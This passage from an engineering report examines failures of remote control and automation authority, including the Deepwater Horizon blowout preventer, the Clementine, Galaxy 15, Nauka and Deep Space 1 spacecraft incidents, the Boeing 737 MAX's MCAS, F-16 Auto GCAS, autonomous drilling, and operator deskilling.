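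This explains the laboratory results well, but its weak point is that a battery with enough power to delay the ram in the laboratory must have had too little on the seabed months earlier. The board attributes the difference to temperature, because batteries deliver less power in the cold. The laboratory was at about 21°C and the sea at about 2°C. Heat from the electronics may have kept the pod near 16°C, but the board calculated that even this was cold enough to matter.

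The judge, who ruled three months after the board published, accepted that the pods' other batteries had been adequately charged when engineers tested them. But the board had already pointed out that a nearly dead battery of this type can show a normal voltage until something draws a realistic current from it, which the early tests had not done. The judge also rejected a theory from Transocean's expert that the deadman had worked. That theory, unlike the board's, relied on a healthy blue battery and on a valve that opened despite its wiring. The board calls its own account the most likely one and does not rule out the others.

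### Why the ram did not seal

All the experts at the trial agreed that the blind shear ram, once it moved, failed to cut through the drill pipe because the pipe was against the side of the bore, partly outside the blades. The ram squeezed the pipe instead. The bore was 47.6 centimetres wide, but the two blades were 45.4 and 38.7. When and why the pipe moved there is also disputed.

The board's explanation is a form of buckling called effective compression. After the pipe rams closed, the drill pipe still contained the full pressure of the well, while the pressure around it, above the rams, was falling as the riser emptied. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the wall on the outside of a slight bend has a little more area than the wall on the inside. Force equals pressure times area, so high pressure inside the pipe pushes hardest towards the outside of the bend and bends the pipe further.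 For example, in a 14-centimetre pipe with a wall about 8 millimetres thick, a pressure difference of 5,000 pounds per square inch, about 340 times atmospheric pressure, has the same buckling effect as squeezing the pipe end to end with a load of roughly 40 tonnes.

Other investigators have proposed that the upward flow bent the pipe, that the drifting rig pulled it aside, or that heavy lifting gear fell on it about half an hour after the explosions. The judge did not choose among these theories but found that the pipe was probably still centered when the deadman should have acted. If so, a working deadman would have sealed the well, and the main lesson would be to change the batteries and check the wiring.

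In the board's account, the crew's one successful command, closing the pipe rams, buckled the pipe. Minutes later the deadman worked, but the ram it closed punctured the pipe and reopened the well the crew had just shut. If that is right, fresh batteries and correct wiring would not have helped, and a disconnect command at 9.48 might not have either.

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council put more weight on the design of the ram. Manufacturers tested shear rams on pipe under tension, which pulls the cut ends apart. In an emergency the pipe may be in compression, which jams the ends into the blades. Preventers had done poorly even in the easier tests. In a 2002 study for the government, five of seven cut the pipe in a workshop, but only three of six did after the researchers allowed for pressure in deep water. Yet a study shortly before the accident had estimated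 that preventers work 99 per cent of the time when needed.

Neither industry guidance nor US regulations required anyone to test the deadman. A Transocean supervisor said nobody had tested Deepwater Horizon's for eight years. The accident killed 11 people and seriously injured 17. The well flowed for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*, before engineers stopped it by closing a new set of valves fitted on top of the failed preventer.

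### Clementine's empty tank

Clementine was an American spacecraft that mapped the Moon in early 1994 while testing sensors for missile defence. It left lunar orbit on 3 May to fly past Geographos, a small asteroid. According to NASA, a computer problem at 14:39 Universal Time on 7 May caused a thruster to fire until it had used all the propellant, leaving the craft in an uncontrollable tumble. Astronomy's *Feb. 19, 1994* reports that the misfire lasted 11 minutes and left Clementine spinning 80 times a minute. The craft could still have reached the asteroid, but it could not have returned useful data while spinning that fast, so its operators kept it in orbit around the Earth.

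No operator ordered the firing, so it was an uncommanded movement like those on the longwalls. It stopped because the tank was empty. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, which built the spacecraft, also blames an onboard computer glitch, and *Lessons Learned from the Clementine Mission*, a study by a National Research Council committee, refers to a software error. None of these descriptions explains how the fault opened the thruster.

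When engineers retell the episode, they often add that the ground team kept sending commands and the computer did not respond. This is plausible, since a computer that had frozen with the thruster on would not respond to commands. But it is less well supported than the rest of the story, because the official descriptions mention only the computer fault, the firing and the tumble.

A signal takes only about a second to travel between the Earth and the Moon, so radio delay was not the problem. Eleven minutes was long enough for an alert team to notice the firing and send a command to stop it. But the command would have worked only if something on board other than the faulty computer could close the thruster's valve.

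### Galaxy 15, the satellite that kept broadcasting

On 5 April 2010 Galaxy 15, an Intelsat television satellite, stopped responding to commands and stopped reporting its condition, but its transmitters stayed on. It drifted slowly east along the equator, about 36,000 kilometres up, and its broadcasts threatened to interfere with other satellites in its path (Clark, 2011, *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*). Such satellites amplify signals from the ground and send them back down, so a drifting one can pick up another satellite's programmes and transmit a second, slightly delayed copy.

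Intelsat most needed to command the satellite to switch off its transmitters. The command could reach the satellite's antenna but got no further than the baseband equipment, the electronics that turn a radio signal into commands the satellite can use. Static electricity had apparently jumped between parts of the satellite and locked up a programmable chip in that equipment. Clark's term "zombie" fairly describes the satellite, which had power, pointed the right way and was working, but which nobody could direct.

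The source of the static is less certain. TV Technology's *Static Blamed for Galaxy 15 Computer Malfunction* reported that Intelsat had ruled out any effect of the sun. But the satellite was passing through severe plasma conditions at the time, and such charged particles can build up static on a spacecraft. SpaceNews reported that an Intelsat vice president said the exact cause of the discharge might never be known.

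Intelsat hoped that Galaxy 15 would reset without a command. The satellite could not keep itself pointed at the Earth indefinitely without help from the ground. Once it turned away, its solar panels would lose the sun, its battery would run down, and its computers would restart when power returned. The company first expected this in late July or early August, then repeatedly revised the date. The battery emptied on 23 December, which reset the system and restored control, according to *Space Security 2011* (2011). The satellite had not responded to commands for 262 days. Intelsat put it into a safe mode with its transmitters off and in January announced plans for a full check before returning it to service.

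The recovery also let investigators rule out a hardware failure, because a broken part would have stayed broken after a restart. For almost nine months, a restart would have restored control of the satellite, but people on the ground could only order one through the locked equipment.

### Nauka and the turning space station

On 29 July 2021 a new Russian laboratory module called Nauka docked with the International Space Station. About three hours later the module's thrusters began to fire, and the whole station started to turn. Control of its orientation was lost for 47 minutes. The station needs the right orientation to collect solar power and keep its antennas on target, and it lost contact with the ground twice for a few minutes.

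SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021) quotes Vladimir Solovyov, flight director of the station's Russian segment, as saying that after a brief software failure the module mistakenly carried out a direct command to fire its engines for withdrawal. The module was attached to the station when it fired its engines to back away. Solovyov described the effect as "some modification of the orientation", though the station turned 540 degrees, or one and a half full rotations.

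Unlike the others, this case began with a command that did take effect. The command resembles the valid but stale orders on the longwalls, since backing away is sensible for a module that has not yet docked. An interlock that blocked the engines while the docking latches were closed might have prevented the trouble.

DW's *Russia blames ISS incident on software glitch* credited NASA's ground crew with fixing the problem, but Solovyov said the propulsion system of Zvezda, an older Russian module, had countered Nauka's thrust. His statement does not establish whether anyone could have ordered Nauka's own engines to stop. Pushing back with another engine uses propellant and leaves the original fault in place, but if that engine is strong enough, it limits the harm even when the faulty machine accepts no commands.

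### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent was AI software that NASA tested on the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Operators usually send a spacecraft a detailed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent general goals, and it planned how to reach them, issued the commands and diagnosed faults. It took charge at 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999, nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that ran the mission. A radio signal takes almost seven minutes to travel that far, so sending a question and receiving the answer takes more than thirteen.

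For most of a day the experiment went well, and the software dealt correctly with a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. on 18 May the team noticed that the software had not shut down the ion engine on schedule. According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the part of Remote Agent that issued commands had stopped, though other parts were still running. No command from the ground had failed, because the software itself was supposed to order the shutdown.

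The cause was a *deadlock*, in which two parts of a program each wait for the other and neither can continue. The command-issuing part of Remote Agent ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the same processor. A thread that needs something from another thread first checks whether it has happened. If it hasn't, the thread goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. Nothing must interrupt those two steps, and programmers normally protect them by marking them as a critical section. Here that protection was missing, and the failure needed only an unlucky interruption:

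1. The first thread checked for an event that had not yet happened.
2. Before it could go to sleep, the processor switched to the second thread.
3. The second thread caused the event and sent the wake-up signal. No thread was asleep yet, so the signal had no effect.
4. The first thread resumed, relied on its outdated check and went to sleep to wait for a signal that had already passed.
5. The second thread then reached a point where it needed the first, and it waited too.

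The command to end the burn came later in the plan, so the software never issued it. Like the timing fault in the longwall emergency stop, this fault was hard to find by testing because the program works correctly when the interruption comes a moment earlier or later.

The ground team investigated the fault before switching the engine off. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* explained that the spacecraft was safe and healthy, so the team avoided any action that might destroy evidence of the fault. The team first sent commands to learn more about the state of the software, and some of these provided useful clues. Late that afternoon it stopped the experiment and turned off the engine. The team could wait because an ion engine pushes only about as hard as the weight of a sheet of paper, so several extra hours of thrust altered the course only slightly. An ordinary thruster had ended Clementine's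 mission by firing for 11 minutes.

The team could stop Remote Agent because the spacecraft's ordinary flight software still received commands from Earth and could end the experiment. It resumed the test later that week and met the remaining 30 per cent or so of the objectives.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* presents the episode as a demonstration that the software could diagnose and fix its own problems. In Rayman's log, however, people noticed that the shutdown had not happened, investigated and intervened. The experiment did show that AI planning software could run a spacecraft, but it is poor evidence that such software can recover on its own when the part that issues commands has frozen. It is equally poor evidence that AI resists being stopped, because the planner had scheduled the shutdown and a conventional program with the same threading error could also have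 frozen.

### A severed path and a frozen controller

A cut connection and a frozen controller can look the same to an operator, because in both cases a command is sent and nothing happens, but they call for very different responses. When the connection is cut, as it was on Deepwater Horizon, the equipment at the far end may still work and lack only instructions. Designers can make it act automatically when contact ends, or give operators another way to reach it, such as an underwater robot.

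When a controller has frozen, sending it commands by another route does not help. Something outside the controller must restart it or take over its actuators. Galaxy 15 restarted by accident when its battery ran out. A watchdog timer, a circuit that resets a computer when it stops signaling that it is running normally, would do this deliberately and much sooner.

Equipment that acts whenever it loses contact can cause needless damage. A preventer that cut the drill pipe at every lost signal, for example, would wreck wells. Requiring three conditions before the deadman activated reduced that risk, but it also made the function depend on more wiring. According to the board, bad wiring drained the blue pod's battery.

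Distance mattered in all five cases mainly because it kept people from reaching the machine. Radio delay mattered much less. Deep Space 1 had by far the longest delay and suffered almost no harm, while signals could reach Clementine and Galaxy 15 within seconds. The speed of the damage mattered more than the delay. The ground team had hours to stop Deep Space 1's ion engine, but a way to stop Clementine's thruster would have had to work within minutes.

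A single point of failure can be hard to recognise. The blowout preventer had five ways of closing its last-resort ram and two pods to carry out the commands, but all of them depended on that one ram. A 2002 risk assessment of the rig's preventer estimated that one valve, which fed fluid to the ram, accounted for 56 per cent of the chance that an emergency disconnect would fail. The two pods were not fully independent either, because the same company maintained both, and both had wiring faults. Duplicating a part protects against random wear, but much less against mistakes that people can repeat on both copies.

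Neither Deep Space 1 nor the space station suffered lasting harm, and in both cases the alternative means of control did not depend on the part that had failed. Deep Space 1's flight software could stop Remote Agent without any action by Remote Agent, and Zvezda's engines could push against Nauka's regardless of what Nauka's software was doing.

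## Automation that is allowed to overrule its operator

Some controllers can overrule their operators even when the cables are intact and the software is running, because designers gave them that power. *Authority* determines whose command takes effect when the operator's and the controller's conflict. Designers settle this in advance, but an operator may not learn what they chose until a conflict occurs. The aircraft systems described here ran fixed programs without AI, while the makers of the drilling software say that parts of it use AI.

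### Interlocks, limits and lockout

The interlock that keeps a pump from running dry blocks one action under one condition, whereas a *hard limit* restricts everything the operator can command. On an Airbus A320 in normal flight, holding the sidestick fully to one side banks the aircraft to 67 degrees and no further.

A *soft limit* resists the operator but yields to force. On a Boeing 777 the control wheel grows heavier beyond 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who thinks the situation requires a steeper bank can push through. The pilot can still use their own judgement, though overriding the limit takes some time and strength. A hard limit protects better against panic, but only if its designers foresaw every emergency in which someone might need to cross it.

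With *lockout*, the manual controls do nothing while the automation runs. This is sensible because a machine under both manual and automatic control can move unexpectedly, as happened when longwall miners ordered the conveyor forward under automatic control. The danger depends on how the lockout ends. An operator who can restore manual control at once with one switch keeps final authority, but one who must wait for the software to finish a sequence or accept the change has no authority until it does.

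### Who drives the drill

In oil drilling, authority is moving from people to software in routine work. The drill bit sits at the end of a long string of steel pipe. From a cabin on the rig, the driller controls how hard the bit presses on the rock (the weight on bit), how fast the pipe turns and how much mud the pumps send down it. Too little weight slows drilling, and too much can stall the bit or make the pipe vibrate. To steer, the crew sends coded commands to a tool near the bit that pushes it to one side, and sensors there send measurements back to the surface.

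In *closed-loop drilling*, software reads the measurements and sets the weight, rotation and steering without waiting for a person. In advisory mode, it only recommends values, and the driller decides whether to use them. *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, reports figures from the oilfield company SLB that suggest this human check slows drilling. SLB's AI system drilled 25 per cent faster in full control than in advisory mode, and 48 per cent faster than the average under manual control. If both comparisons use the same baseline, advisory mode was about 18 per cent faster than manual control (1.48 divided by 1.25), and removing the driller's approval accounted for the rest of the gain. SLB measured its own product, so the figures need some caution.

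SLB's best-known case is Peregrino C, a platform off Brazil in a field run by the Norwegian company Equinor. SLB (2024) announced that its software had drilled 99 per cent of a 2.6-kilometre section in "autonomous control mode". One program handled the pipe on the rig floor, a second ran the drilling, and a third planned the path and adjusted the steering. SLB also claimed a 60 per cent gain in drilling speed over five wells, without naming the baseline. SLB didn't explain in the announcement why the remaining 26 metres were drilled outside the autonomous mode. The reason matters to the question of control, because the software may have been unable to continue or the driller may have stepped in.

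The percentage of metres drilled autonomously is a poor measure of how much authority the driller has. A driller who can take over at any moment has full authority even while the system drills 99 per cent of the section, but loses it at a critical moment if the controls don't respond for twenty seconds while gas enters the well. A paper by SLB and the Kuwait Oil Company, quoted in JPT's *SLB Celebrates a 99% Autonomously Drilled Well Section for Equinor*, describes the driller's new job as monitoring the system, validating its decisions and "intervening when necessary". That description leaves out which controls work in which mode.

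Handing control back to the driller is difficult because a half-drilled well cannot simply be switched off. Pipe that stands still can stick to the wall of the hole, and stopping the pumps slightly lowers the pressure at the bottom, which may be enough to let oil or gas in. A good handover therefore leaves the bit off the bottom and the mud circulating where conditions allow, and shows the driller what the software was doing when it gave up control. According to JPT, SLB's move from advice to full control required software that could work out the state of the rig from several sensors and handle lost signals from the bit "without overreacting". The driller must be able to close the blowout preventer in every mode, because a crew may have only minutes to act, as on Deepwater Horizon.

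Halliburton (2026), a competitor of SLB, claimed in March the first fully automated well placement guided by geology, off Guyana with ExxonMobil. Software interpreted the rock around the bit, steered to stay inside the oil-bearing layer and ran the rig's machinery. Halliburton says the section finished about 15 per cent ahead of plan, moving pipe in and out of the hole took about 33 per cent less time, and the system placed some 470 metres of well in the reservoir. JPT's *Halliburton Reports Fully Automated Well Placement Offshore Guyana* attributes these figures to the company, and the project presumably also set the plan used for comparison.

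Halliburton considers it an advantage that the system removes the traditional separation between interpreting the rock and drilling it. On a conventional well, that separation also serves as a check, because a geologist reads the measurements and discusses them with the people steering, and either side can object. Removing it saves the time the discussion took, but someone watching a screen can then object only after the software has begun to act.

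### One sensor and a repeated command

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when an override goes wrong. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Two surfaces on a 737's tail raise and lower its nose, as SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* explains. Pulling the control column moves the elevators, which act quickly. The stabiliser, the larger surface that carries them, tilts slowly to hold a steady load so the pilot does not have to keep pulling. Pilots make this adjustment, called trim, with electric switches on the column or by turning a wheel by hand.

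The MAX had bigger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was steep. A wing stalls if this angle grows too large. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted, and the reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors was above a threshold.

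One bad sensor could therefore trigger MCAS. The American regulator's review of the aircraft, FAA (2020), identified two further faults that made a false reading far more dangerous. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so several commands could add up to more than the elevators could counter. And when a pilot used the trim switches to correct the movement, releasing them reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

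Boeing had also let MCAS bypass an interlock that protected pilots. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an article on the specialist blog Satcom Guru, quotes an international review which found that on every Boeing before the MAX, a pilot could stop a runaway stabiliser by moving the column alone. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back on the column, and the interlock would have disabled it then. With the bypass, pulling back, a pilot's most natural response to a dropping nose, no longer had any effect on the stabiliser. Against a faulty MCAS, the pilot also had to use the trim switches within the same three seconds.

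### What the crews tried

The first crew to encounter the fault, on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, landed safely. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and the stabiliser repeatedly moved to push the nose down. The captain noticed and disconnected the stabiliser's motor with two cut-out switches. When he reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

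A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. The NTSB counted more than 20 automatic nose-down inputs to the stabiliser in about the last six minutes. The pilots countered them with the electric switches but did not identify the problem as a runaway stabiliser, and they were busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were mostly shorter and no longer cancelled each input. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

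Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots about the hazard and the cut-out procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-out, but all 157 people aboard died. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the EAIB, traces the stabiliser's position second by second. The stabiliser was set at 4.6 before MCAS first acted, and a lower setting pushes the nose further down.

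| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again, and the captain interrupts it by trimming nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew uses the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, and the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |
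| 05:43:11 | With the power restored, the crew makes two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The cut-out blocked the third command, as its designers intended, but left the stabiliser where the earlier commands had put it. To keep the nose up, the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) for two and a half minutes. Meanwhile, the engines stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

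At 05:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said no, tried to trim by hand and reported nine seconds later that that did not work either. The trim wheel was probably too stiff to turn, because fast air pressing on the tail loads the screw that tilts the stabiliser, and pulling on the column adds to the load. The earlier Lion Air crew had turned the same kind of wheel successfully in less extreme conditions.

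That left the electric motor, but the cut-out switches disconnected the pilots' own electric trim along with the automatic commands. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic commands. The Ethiopian crew could not use the motor without also reactivating MCAS. They restored the power, presumably to get the motor back, and trimmed for only a moment. It is unclear why they did not hold the trim switch longer, which would have kept MCAS from acting. Five seconds after their last trim input, MCAS acted for the fourth time, and both recorders stopped 23 seconds later.

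Investigators disagree about why the sensor failed. The EAIB points to electrical and flight-control faults that had appeared since the aircraft was new, and notes that a bird strike cannot explain them. The NTSB believes that something, most likely a bird, knocked off the sensor's vane. It also disputes the Ethiopian finding that crews lacked documents about MCAS, because Boeing had sent information to all operators four months before the crash. The cause of the fault matters for blame and maintenance, but much less for deciding how much authority the software should have. A program that can control the tail has to tolerate both bird strikes and bad wiring, because both are foreseeable.

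### The pilots Boeing had assumed

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and rated the danger "major", one grade below "hazardous" and two below "catastrophic". It chose that rating because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, correct the trim at once and follow a memorised procedure. American rules also required that pilots be able to do this without exceptional skill or strength.

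Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but the tests did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. On the real flights, that reading also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the column to warn of a stall, and brought up warnings that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The airline pilots had to pick out the stabiliser's movement, which had been the one clear symptom in the simulator, from among others that suggested different faults.

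AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from the assumptions. Even on the flight that landed safely, the captain reached the cut-out switches only after several nose-down movements.

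### Must a person always have the last word?

Many people drew the lesson that a human should always be able to overrule the machine. Laid out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Designers can't foresee every situation, so any controller will sometimes be wrong.
2. A person on the spot can recognise when it is wrong.
3. That person can act in time, and has the strength and the controls to do so.
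4. When person and controller disagree, following the person does less harm overall.
5. The person should therefore always prevail.

MCAS shows that automated controllers are sometimes wrong. Whether a person can recognise the error depends heavily on what the machine shows them, and one of the three MAX crews never recognised it. The Ethiopian crew did, but ran out of strength and working controls. These failures show that a formal right to overrule the machine is of little use without the information and means to exercise it. They aren't evidence against human authority itself.

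The claim that following the person does less harm is the weak one, because it depends on frequencies and consequences that vary between situations. Even if it is usually true, it may not always be. Setting a human against a machine is also somewhat misleading, since an automatic override is a decision that a designer made years earlier, with time to think. The operator knows things about the present that the designer could not, but may also be frightened, exhausted or unconscious.

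A defender of the operator's final authority can argue from responsibility instead of frequencies, on the principle that whoever answers for an outcome must be able to determine it. That is a good reason not to blame a pilot for what a hidden program did, but it does not justify always giving the operator final control, because passengers also have a stake in the outcome. In March 2015, a Germanwings first officer had final control of an airliner when he locked his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew it into a mountainside, killing all 150 people aboard.

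### A fighter that pulls itself up

The strongest practical case for letting a machine overrule its pilot is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 fighter. Hard turns can drain the blood from a pilot's head until he passes out, and a pilot chasing a target may stop watching the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground (controlled flight into terrain).

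According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, the system is required to activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

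A rough calculation shows how late that is. An aircraft pulling out of a dive follows an arc of radius v²/a, where v is its speed and a is the upward acceleration left after subtracting gravity. It loses (v²/a)(1 − cos θ) of height, where θ is the angle of the dive. At 250 metres a second, with about 4 g left over and a 30-degree dive, the radius is about 1,590 metres and the loss about 210, plus any height used in rolling the wings level first. The aircraft is descending at 125 metres a second, so it would cover those 210 metres in 1.7 seconds if nobody did anything, which leaves no time to ask the pilot for permission.

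The late trigger also makes the system more likely to be right. A pilot who knew the ground was close would normally have pulled up already, so one who hasn't by then is probably unaware of it. The same reasoning would not have applied to MCAS, which acted on a high reading that either a healthy aircraft or a broken sensor could produce.

Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by automatic ground collision avoidance differ slightly. One account from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 and 12, and Lockheed Martin gives 12 and 13. These look like the same tally at different dates. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports continuing upgrades but no newer total. All the counts come from organisations that built or fly the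 system, and a "save" is a judgement about what would have happened without it.

That judgement is easy when the pilot is unconscious. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who had blacked out when the system pulled his F-16 away from the ground. AFRL makes the much more ambitious claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Combined with the 75 per cent share, that would mean preventing nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, and a dozen saves are too few to establish it.

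Strictly speaking, Auto GCAS doesn't overrule an unconscious pilot, because he isn't commanding anything. The harder case is a conscious pilot who is sure that he has room. Auto GCAS acts against him, but Lockheed Martin says that he can override it, so he keeps final control and is prevented only from hitting the ground through inattention. Auto GCAS is a counterexample to the view that a machine should never act against an operator's current command, but it is consistent with the view that an operator should be able to override the machine.

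The Germanwings first officer could also have insisted, so only a hard limit could have stopped him. But a hard limit can also kill people. In 2009 an airliner that had lost power in both engines after hitting birds landed safely on the Hudson River in New York. A program that refused all descents away from a runway would have tried to make the plane climb without power, causing it to stall.

### What a justified override needs

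Designers can decide whether a controller should override its operator by comparing expected losses. Let p be the chance that the controller is right when the two disagree, L the loss if it wrongly gives way, and F the loss if it wrongly takes over. Overriding is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F. For Auto GCAS, L is an aircraft and its pilot, while F is usually an unwanted pull of a few seconds. If L is a hundred times F, overriding is better whenever p exceeds about 1 per cent. For MCAS, giving way meant poorer handling in a rare part of flight, while a false activation could start a dive. If F is ten times L, the controller has to be right in at least 91 per cent of disagreements, but with one failed sensor MCAS was wrong every time.

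Designers can improve both p and F. Better sensors make the controller more likely to be right, and limits on its force reduce the damage when it is wrong. The operator also needs to be able to see why the machine is acting and to have a way to override it. Most of the changes that the FAA required before the MAX flew again fall into these four categories.

| Need | MCAS as first delivered | After the changes |
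|---|---|---|
| Sound sensors | One sensor could trigger it | It uses both, with protection against a failed one |
| Limited force | Repeated movements could add up beyond the pilots' control | It acts once per high-angle event and leaves the elevators enough movement to control the nose |
| A visible reason | The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge | The alert works on every MAX, and pilots have new checklists and training |
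| A way out | Survival could depend on a quick and correct procedure | Safety no longer depends on how fast the crew completes it |

A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which, so the automation should disengage. This is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly without it. A function that an aircraft cannot do without needs at least three sensors, so that the system can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two.

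With the listed changes, the regulator aimed to make it much less likely that a crew would need the cut-out switches, and to limit how far the stabiliser could have moved by the time they did. None of the changes alters what the switches disconnect. A better cut-out would stop the automation but leave the operator every powered control that still works. On a drilling rig, a single action would end the automatic mode and leave the pumps, the pipe and the blowout preventer under the driller's control.

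## Dependence on automation that people can no longer replace

Returning the controls to a driller or a pilot helps only if that person can still use them. An operator who has watched a plant run itself for five years may not know which switch to press, even if every control is within reach and working. This weakness grows while the automation is working well and can stay hidden until the automation stops. Most of the evidence concerns conventional automation, though some recent studies and the newest oilfield systems involve AI.

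### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators' main job is then to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. By then something is probably wrong with the process, so the operators need more skill than usual, even though they have had less practice.

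Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of when and how far to move a control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching automation run the process, the experienced operator may perform like the novice and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy corrections.

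Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, because people build such knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day still relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Even an expert needs to know what the plant is currently doing before taking over. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from automation immediately must act without that preparation.

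According to laboratory studies that Bainbridge cites, even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, but they may not notice when an alarm is broken. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose the town's water tank springs a leak that slowly grows. The controller runs the pump for longer, so the level on the screen stays within its usual limits until the leak exceeds what the pump can deliver. The operator sees the first sign of the leak when it is already large.

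Bainbridge suggested letting operators run an automated process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulators where that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, though that practice may have left the operators better prepared for a failure.

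### Skill loss and takeover times

Airline pilots are a good test of whether automation erodes manual skill, because their work is highly automated. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Pilots don't join the two fleets at random, but lack of practice is a likely explanation because recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

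Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The sample is small, but the result is worrying for process plants, where taking over from automation depends more on diagnosis than on dexterity.

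*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

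*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a randomized trial that gives firmer evidence, though only about high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to generative AI did better during practice but then scored lower in an exam without it. They had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use AI agents from the start and may never acquire the knowledge needed to step in. Retraining can restore a rusty skill fairly quickly, but an operator who never had the skill must learn it from the beginning.

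Aviation regulators already assume that flying skills fade without practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites the pilot and colonoscopy studies along with the American rule that an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A pilot can meet that rule without doing much hand flying between take-off and landing.

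Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control during a simulated motorway journey at 70 miles an hour, when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in the longest of those times. Understanding the situation can take longer than resuming control, which is all these times measure. A driver can look through the windscreen, but an operator at a distant screen has to infer the state of a plant from its readings.

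### RoboWell and the unmanned coal face

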